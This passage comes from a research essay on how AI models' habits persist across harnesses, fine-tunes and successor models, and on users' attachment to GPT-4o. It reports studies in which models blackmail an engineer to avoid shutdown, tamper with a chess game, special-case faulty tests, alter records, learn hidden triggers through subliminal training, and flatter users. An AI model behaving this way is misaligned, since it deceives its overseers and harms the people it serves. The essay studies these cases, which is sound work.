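Models can also adapt to tools. A developer can train a model by having it attempt tasks through a harness and rewarding it when the result passes the tests. The model then learns the tool names, formats and routines that work in that harness. According to OpenAI's Gabriel Chua, as relayed by Willison (2026), OpenAI trains its Codex models with the Codex harness present.

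File editing is the clearest example. OpenAI trains its models to write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. Anthropic trains Claude to quote a passage and supply its replacement. Heule and Katz found that either model could use either format, but that the unfamiliar one led to more mistakes and more reasoning, which costs money. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it learned in training. OpenAI tells outside developers that adopting its patch tool is a major way to improve GPT-5.3-Codex's performance. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how outside tools, including Warp, managed to support it.

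A small model trained on examples from one harness can perform much worse in others. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four downloadable models that other groups had fine-tuned for programming. One solved 49.7 per cent of tasks in OpenHands, the source of its training examples, but only 20.4 per cent in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6 per cent in OpenHands to 8.4 per cent in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode could not read its requests to use tools.

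Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gaps to fine-tuning because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But the original models also scored much lower, and one fell from 29 to 8 per cent between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional loss. The fine-tuned model still beat the original in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and harness. Fine-tuning in one harness therefore taught skills that mostly carried over to others, along with conventions specific to that harness.

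In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of conventions in a simulated household. They trained agents to call 13 simple tools, such as "Go", then grouped the same actions into five tools with different names. Agents trained in a harness with little guidance did far worse after the change, even though the chores were the same, while those trained with fuller guidance handled the change better.

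The large developers' models seem less tied to their makers' tools. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 difficult tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Li and colleagues found that Claude performed best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and that GPT never performed best in Codex. One possible reason is that Claude Code uses ordinary tools. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that Claude Code is based on a text editor and bash, the standard tool for typing commands on many computers. Mini-SWE-agent also uses bash.

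These studies mostly measure whether the agent finished the task. A model could solve as many tasks in a rival's harness as in its own but ask for permission less often, and the pass rate would not show the difference.

A developer that owns both the model and the harness can change them together, which makes it easier to drop a bad habit. But if it trains each new model in a harness designed around the previous model, a habit might persist without any customer asking for it. That would be inertia inside the company rather than lock-in through dependence.

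### What a shared protocol carries over

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. A firm can write one MCP connection to its calendar, for example, and use it with any harness that supports the standard. Harnesses are also becoming more alike in other ways. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Inside the Harness* that between April and July 2026, Codex copied Claude Code's hook names word for word. Hooks are the points at which a user's own scripts can run.

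All this makes it easier to connect a different model, but it doesn't make the new model behave like the old one. The calendar connection specifies how to request that a meeting be deleted. Whether the agent first asks the person who arranged the meeting depends on the model, unless someone has written a rule about it. A firm that wants the same behaviour from every model can put a confirmation step in the harness, but it will do so only if someone has noticed that the old model asked first.

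Anthropic has tried to separate the stable parts of its own agent service from the parts that depend on a particular model. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes fixed interfaces for the record of the work and for the tools, with a replaceable harness between them. When a new model makes part of the harness obsolete, Anthropic's engineers can replace that part without disturbing the rest. Customers who use the service leave some of the adapting to Anthropic, but they then depend on the company for more than the model.

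### Moving a long history to another provider

Switching providers in the middle of a task can be expensive because the harness resends the agent's record of its work at every step. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored in a *cache*, but a new provider has not cached the record and charges full price for it.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent the same histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and a Qwen model that did not. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as staying with DeepSeek for a history of 10,000 tokens, 25 times for 100,000 and 26 times for 200,000. Part of the extra cost arose because Qwen's tokenizer split the same history into 34 to 40 per cent more tokens.

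But sending the history to Qwen cost 44 to 47 per cent less than sending it to DeepSeek without the cache. A customer who moves therefore gives up a discount, which they would also lose by pausing until DeepSeek's cache expired. Sending a 200,000-token history also costs little, roughly three US cents at the Qwen list price in the paper. It would cost more with a more expensive model, and Lu and colleagues tested only one pair of providers.

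The charge applies mainly to the first request, because the new provider then has the history cached. A new task has no history to move. Caches are also specific to a model, so a customer who upgrades to the same developer's next model in the middle of a task loses the discount too. Customers therefore have a reason to finish a task with the model that began it, but the charge gives a developer little reason to preserve a flawed disposition.

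The new model's behaviour may be a bigger problem than the cost. Heule and Katz explain that it has to continue a conversation full of another model's work, including calls to tools it may not have. Cursor adds instructions to warn it about this. Sending a summary instead would be cheaper, but it can lose important details. In a test by Lu and colleagues with artificial agent records, deleting any one early observation cut the success rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

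### Agents that deal with other firms' agents

A model's defaults can also affect people who never chose the model. Suppose a haulage company sells spare lorry space through an agent. Most of its customers buy through agents based on one popular model, which by default accepts the first reasonable offer, and the haulier has set its prices accordingly. The developer then trains the next version to ask for three quotes. The customers pay less and the haulier loses money. The haulier could not have kept its customers' agents on the old version, and the developer had no reason to tell it that the version was being retired.

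This kind of reliance would not normally lock in the old default, because the haulier is not the developer's customer. It could if agents came to depend on one another's habits. If most sellers' agents rejected any order that the buyer's agent had not repeated back, a model that stopped repeating orders would have them rejected, and the developer's own customers would complain. The developer would then face the same problem as the browser makers, who could not introduce a new protocol until it looked enough like the old one to pass through other companies' equipment.

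The harness studies offer only indirect evidence on this. Li and colleagues, and Liu and Han, gave their agents tasks that did not involve dealing with other firms' agents. Anthropic's planning, writing and testing agents did rely on one another, and the engineer spent several rounds adjusting the tester until its judgements were reasonable. But one person controlled all three agents and could change them together, which separate firms cannot do.

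The CAPTCHA case did involve an outsider, the website's owner, who had chosen neither GPT-6 Astra nor openJiuwen. The owner benefited from the model's habit of handing CAPTCHAs back to a person. In one run of one task, an automatic message from the harness led the model to drop that habit.

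## Fine-tuned models and models trained on other models' output

A harness can change what an agent does without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights, and it can carry dispositions from one model to another in two ways. A firm may fine-tune an existing model for its own work, and the result starts out with the dispositions of its *base*, meaning here the model it was made from. Or a developer may train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the older model's habits may pass on without anyone choosing them. A firm that fine-tunes a model has built on it and stands to lose that work, but there may be no one in that position when a model is only trained on another's output.

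### Corrections that fit one model

Many firms fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of changes, called an adapter, to add to them. Suppose one table of weights has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. An adapter of *rank* 8 describes the change to that table as the product of two smaller tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold 64,000 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated change.

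An adapter is therefore a list of corrections to one set of weights, and there is no reason to expect them to suit another model. *LoRA-X* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes this as a problem whenever someone updates the base model. It adds that the people using an adapter may not have the training data they would need to retrain it.

### When the host retires the base

A customer who fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's API supplies the examples and can use the resulting model, but never receives the weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the fine-tuned model runs only until OpenAI retires its base model. In April 2026, for instance, the company gave six months' notice that it would remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. It recommends general models as replacements, so the customer has to recreate the specialised behaviour with a prompt or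 by fine-tuning again.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since 2 July, only customers that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start a new training job, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud. On its Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft would keep these versions running until 31 March 2027, and it invited OpenAI's own customers to bring their training data to Microsoft. For GPT-4.1, it promises to run fine-tuned models for a year after it retires the base model.

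Customers depend on the old model because they have paid for fine-tuning that they would lose with it, and a large company is running the model for longer as a result. But the extension only delays the retirement of particular versions. It gives OpenAI little reason to train GPT-4o's habits into a new model, because customers would have to redo their fine-tuning however closely the new model's behaviour resembled GPT-4o's.

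### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer retires a hosted model, customers can lose their work, but the model's flaws go too. If the weights are downloadable, both can remain after the developer withdraws the model. The developer can delete the files from its own page but not the copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

Suppose a developer finds that its downloadable model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and publishes corrected weights the same week. A clinic is running a version that one person fine-tuned for medical use and another compressed to fit on a cheaper machine. The correction reaches the clinic only if the first person fine-tunes the new weights, the second compresses the result, and the clinic installs it, but any of them may have lost interest in the project years ago.

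Such chains are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traced large family trees of fine-tuned models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on example answers accounted for 21 per cent of downloads from the same site, models given further general training for 16 per cent, and compressed models for 4 per cent. Models at least two steps removed from the original accounted for 7 per cent.

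*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that related models resemble each other, but in traits such as licences and languages, which are weak evidence about behaviour. More worryingly for anyone trying to trace a flaw, it found that as models descend from one another, the notes describing them get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The clinic might therefore struggle to find out that its model comes from the faulty one.

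How much of the base's behaviour survives in these descendants probably depends on when the base learned it. A refusal can survive fine-tuning, as it did in the Llama model that kept refusing a question about steroids whatever persona researchers gave it. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from the original pretraining is far more robust. If that holds generally, a descendant is more likely to keep a bias from the base's pretraining than the caution the base's developer added afterwards.

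The developer can still fix its next model, so a flaw it cannot remove from weights it has already released is not behavioural lock-in. It is more like the TLS case, where faulty equipment stayed in service because nobody could replace it all. The harm may still be large, and a developer that expects to find flaws later has a reason to think harder before releasing weights than before offering the same model through an API.

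### Carrying a fine-tune to a new base

People who hold the weights may be able to move their fine-tuning to a new base model without repeating it. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests a method that subtracts the old base's weights from the fine-tuned model's and adds the difference to the new base, with no further training. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the new base has 0.48 in the same place, the method sets it to 0.51. The resulting model often performed about as well as the new base did after ordinary fine-tuning, and some abilities acquired in post-training also transferred.

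A firm would want a stronger assurance than "often", so it would still have to test the result. The method also requires closely related base models, since the same position has to do roughly the same job in both. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) offers another way to move a fine-tune between versions without retraining or extra data. If the versions have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last layer of the smaller one. *LoRA-X* restricts the adapter from the start so that it will fit related image models. Its adapters kept a visual style that an ordinary adapter lost when transferred.

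The subtraction removes whatever the old base did before fine-tuning, so a flaw in that base should not carry over to the new one. But if the fine-tuning partly corrected such a flaw, the correction would carry over even if the new base didn't need it. For example, a firm that trained a long-winded base to be brief would add the same push towards brevity to a new base that was already brief, and might end up with a model that barely answers.

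Someone who fine-tuned GPT-4o through an API cannot use any of these methods, because they have neither set of weights. But they usually have the training examples, which they can reuse on any model that a supplier lets them fine-tune. A firm that has kept and checked its dataset is therefore much less locked in than one that has only the model.

### How the goblins got into GPT-5.5

Traits can also spread when nobody wants them and no customer relies on them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one example through several generations of its models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

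The investigators found that the habit was concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained the model for that personality with a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, this signal scored answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than other answers to the same problem.

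That explained why Nerdy users saw goblins, but not why other users did. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the personality it was rewarded in. OpenAI also says a habit like this can strengthen when a model writes answers during training, some contain the tic, and the company uses some of those answers as examples for further training. GPT-5.5's examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

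OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training and used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. In Codex, the company instead added an instruction telling the model not to use them.

The goblin habit persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 because OpenAI did not know where it came from. Once OpenAI found the source, the habit was easy to fix, and only users who liked the Nerdy personality lost anything. Later models inherited the habit, but it was not locked in, though anyone who saw only that it had survived several releases could easily have thought it was.

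### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A word like "goblin" is easy to search for, but in 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the central experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. A second student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. When asked to name their favourite animal, the first student was often more likely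 than the second to name the one its teacher loved.

With politicians in place of animals, one student based on the small Qwen2.5-7B model named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for its control. A statistical classifier given the two teachers' numbers was barely better than chance at telling them apart, so a developer could not rely on a simple filter to catch the trait. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician 20 to 25 per cent of the time but, as a side effect, declined less often after learning from a teacher that had one.

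But the effect was uneven. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Gemma, a small model from Google, showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. Training on chess moves passed on the preferences less well than training on numbers did.

Traits normally pass from teacher to student only when the two models share a base. In the original work on subliminal learning, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes a recent exception, in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Even so, a developer could probably prevent most of this transfer by pretraining a new base for its next generation, but not by continuing to retrain the same one.

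A student model can pick up cheating from its teacher, as well as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the pieces' positions. A student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games. The same model without this training did so in 10.9 per cent, and students of non-cheating or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

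The researchers also trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, replied in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name, but never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. A developer that tested this student on ordinary prompts might never discover the behaviour.

In some of these experiments, including the chess one, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens rather than from the numbers alone. A company has these probabilities for its own models, but an outsider who collects a model's answers usually doesn't. However, Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent using only the teacher's ordinary written answers to unrelated questions.

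A model's traits may also pass to another model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model. The student still acquired the judge's hidden trait, and removing the difference in scores between judges with and without the trait stopped the transfer. An old grader could therefore influence a new model without writing any of its training text.

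Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the best reason to doubt that subliminal learning matters much in practice. They found little or no transfer when the adapter's rank was too low or too high, and none when they trained all of a model's weights. Transfer also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 per cent of answers with Qwen's usual system prompt, but in 12.9 per cent with an empty one.

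The later *Beyond Owls* does not settle the matter, because its student models were all trained with LoRA too. The original work with GPT-4.1 does not settle it either, because it used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models. A firm that fine-tunes with LoRA on another model's output should take the risk seriously. It is much less certain whether traits pass this way between a large developer's successive models, which may be trained quite differently.

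### Honest answers with cheating on their mind

Traits can also pass between models through reasoning, which is easier to explain. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini was given programming problems with one incorrect test each, so it could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing code that treated the faulty case specially. The experimenters told it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then discarded every solution that cheated and checked many of the remaining 146 by hand.

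The researchers then trained the model on these honest solutions, leaving out the instruction that had encouraged cheating. The trained model cheated significantly more often than before, although none of the training examples had a cheating answer. The written reasoning in the examples probably caused this. In half of them it mentioned the tests, and in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them, even though the code that followed was honest.

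This effect was only partly subliminal, because the same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. They made GPT-4.1 cheat less, since it had started from a high rate, but examples that kept the original instruction reduced its cheating more. The experimenters are almost certain that this is not why today's leading models cheat. Still, a developer that reuses an old model's reasoning and checks only whether the final answers are good could pass on a habit it was trying to remove.

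### What people write about AI

Old models can also influence new ones through what people write about them, because developers pretrain models on text that includes stories, research papers and news articles about badly behaved AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its own values.

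The model trained on ordinary internet text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most writing about AI cut this to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the text, raised it only to 51 per cent. Adding the same amount about well-behaved systems reduced it to 9 per cent. Many of those documents described the situations in the test, but on separate questions with no matching documents, the ones about well-behaved systems still cut bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the ones about misbehaving systems made no difference.

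After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on examples of good behaviour made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The effects of pretraining data can therefore last through post-training. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra stories of misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

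The results from Tice and colleagues are weak evidence that a model's reputation locks in its successors' character. They tested writing about AI in general, not about a named product, and their models answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting. They also found that adding good examples in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. A developer could therefore counteract a bad reputation without starting again, and customers would not have to rewrite anything first.

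### Training directly against a trait

One objection to worries about inheritance is that developers can train away a trait they know about. The goblin example supports Forethought's view that such "direct inertia" is easy to overcome when the habit is narrow.

Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people are a better test of whether broad attitudes are harder to shift. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

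The researchers also used an even less direct method, training the model on conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This worked as well with 3 million tokens as the best of the direct datasets did with about 85 million, and the resulting model also behaved better on a wider assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the blackmail-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

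A model's broad attitudes can be changed, sometimes without many resources, but training it only against the one bad behaviour someone noticed is a poor way to do it. This can even make matters worse by hiding a symptom of the broader problem. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic looked for failures in other simulated workplaces and describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

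Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that changing a small share of a model's training examples could shift its motivation. Their models chose ships for trading voyages, either to make the most profit or to follow a charter of fairer rules. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13 per cent.

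When asked about the charter, however, this model endorsed it about as readily as the one that still obeyed it. A developer that checked the attitude by asking the model would have thought that nothing had changed. The ships were an invented setting and the motive had been instilled only recently, so a disposition that a company's models have had for years might change less easily. But the result suggests that measuring an inherited attitude may be harder than changing it.

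Broader remedies are likely to change more of what customers see. Deleting mentions of goblins affects a few metaphors, while teaching a model to reason differently about ethics could also change how it refuses, how much it explains itself and when an agent stops to ask permission. A developer whose model many customers depend on might therefore prefer the narrow fix, even though it leaves more of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure how their training affected customers' software, so it is unknown how often developers face this choice.

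### Old examples on a new base

Inheritance and dependence can also combine within a customer's firm. The valuation company's old training examples, like its old tests, could bring back a flaw. Suppose the company fine-tuned its model on 8,000 past reports that the sycophantic version had drafted. The developer then replaces that version with one that challenges doubtful figures. The company still has the reports, so it fine-tunes the new model on them, and the new model learns to accept whatever value the client suggests.

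Removing the worst reports may not be enough. The 164 ship examples were 2 per cent of their dataset, and the honest programming solutions had already been filtered. The company would do better to have the new model redraft the reports and its valuers check a good sample of them. Checking 800 reports at ten minutes each would take about 133 hours. That is a real switching cost, and the company has little reason to pay it if the valuations mislead the lenders.

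## Users' habits and attachment: the case of GPT-4o

People who only chat with a model may resist changes to it, even though they have no code to repair or training data to redo. In August 2025, ChatGPT users got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days of its removal, and it stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except perhaps the original one. Many people probably got their idea of how a chatbot talks from GPT-4o.

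### The April 2025 update

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. The company explains what went wrong with the April update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody had the sycophantic version for much more than five days.

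OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it on the basis of their response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

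This episode shows how users' approval can put a flaw into a model, but it is poor evidence of lock-in, because people had almost no time to get used to the new version and OpenAI withdrew it at once.

GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The people who in August demanded GPT-4o's return were therefore defending a model with a milder form of the April flaw.

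### Removal, return and restrictions

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

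After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it sometimes received answers from another model. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who confided in GPT-4o were therefore especially likely to be switched to another model mid-conversation. This let OpenAI limit GPT-4o's behaviour where it could do the most harm without removing it from the list of models users could choose.

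OpenAI had reasons to want to retire GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

In the summer of 2025, journalists reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots appeared to have fostered delusions or self-harm, including a few suicides. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) mentions multiple lawsuits and cites filings by the Raine family, whose teenage son had died by suicide. According to those filings, OpenAI's own account of GPT-5's safety testing showed that the company had not tested adequately for such behaviour.

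Subscribers' protests pressured OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, but the lawsuits gave it a reason to remove the model, since it might have to pay damages if GPT-4o encouraged a vulnerable person's delusions. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

### The retirement and the six-month delay

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. That was 190 days after the first removal, so the protest delayed the retirement by about six months at most. OpenAI might have allowed some of that time even without the protest. If it had allowed the three months that it later gave paying users of GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-4o would have been retired in early November 2025, and the protest would have added only about 14 weeks. But OpenAI may have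 lengthened its transition periods because of what happened with GPT-4o.

The announcement said nothing would change in the API "at this time". But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version used in ChatGPT. Older dated snapshots remained, the newest from November 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never released one. People who missed the GPT-4o they had been talking to in 2025 therefore couldn't get it back by paying for API access.

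Businesses that used the older snapshots had more time, because GPT-4o stays in the API for 11 months after leaving ChatGPT. The ordinary timetable for business customers kept a version of GPT-4o available for longer than the protest kept it in ChatGPT.

### What 0.1 per cent means

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because it had improved the newer models' personality and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026. About 900,000 people were therefore choosing GPT-4o each day if OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of weekly users, and fewer if it meant daily users.

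The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could still use it. Since August, only paying users had been able to choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. They also had to select it, because it was no longer the default. As with the health plans in Handel's study, the fact that most people stay with a default is weak evidence that they prefer it.

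But anyone deeply attached to GPT-4o had a strong reason to make that small effort, and paying users who never did probably didn't miss it much. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that few people would lose a lot from the retirement, though it doesn't measure how much those few would lose.

### What the protesters wanted

Two studies of posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o describe what people objected to. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025 and coded them with a second researcher. About 27 per cent expressed a relationship with the model and 13 per cent a practical dependence on it. Both figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both. Most of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

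The practical complaints resembled those of firms whose prompts stop working. Users had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their routines around them, and one described losing a partner in a creative business. The relationships were harder to replace. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A firm can rewrite a prompt until a new model gives acceptable answers, but this user didn't believe any other model could be Rui.

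Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them into categories. It labelled 22,879 posts as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes, with up to two reasons recorded per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---:|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
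| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

These percentages are approximate because the study has so far checked the model's coding of reasons against only one person's, on 200 posts, and their agreement was moderate for several categories.

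The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each. Even among GPT-4o's 900,000 remaining users, the protesters were probably a small minority, since 6,270 is less than 1 per cent of that number. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts. People who were mildly annoyed, or who liked GPT-5 better, had little reason to use the hashtag.

Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. In Lai's sample, 31 posts used strong language about losing a choice, such as "forced" or "imposed", and 52 per cent of these also made arguments about rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. In Wu's sample, 46 per cent of the posts that made a demand wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, which was the most common demand. Access to GPT-4o was demanded in 42 per cent, and 21 per cent objected to changes in the model's behaviour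 while it was still in service, such as the switching of sensitive conversations to other models. Some asked for rights or better treatment for the AI.

A company could meet some of these demands without keeping a flawed disposition, for example by giving more notice and explaining the change. But posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had announced it two weeks ahead. OpenAI reversed its decision after the smaller protest in August but not after the larger one in February, so the number of angry posts is a poor guide to what a developer will do. By February, OpenAI had newer models that it considered adequate replacements and could point to how few people still chose GPT-4o.

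### Grief after an update

Users have become attached to other chatbots too. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the GPT-4o case with an earlier one involving Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, Replika removed erotic roleplay. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some took it as a romantic rejection.

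*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), in the Harvard Gazette, describes the study, which was published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent on Replika's forum and 15 per cent on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

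The larger change at Replika fits the idea that people become more attached to an app that offers intimacy. But Replika's update was abrupt, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The two companies also removed different things, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The researchers counted words in posts and did not assess anyone clinically. De Freitas suspects that Reddit users react more strongly than the average person, partly because they may have fewer friends offline.

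How a company ends such a relationship may also affect how people take it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied online communities of people with AI companions and found that their reactions depended on whom or what they held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they considered the companion. No platform had designed a way for these relationships to end. A better ending might make it easier for a company to retire a flawed model, since users would have less to fear from the change.

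### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

People may like sycophantic answers even from a chatbot they have never used before, and several experiments have tested this.

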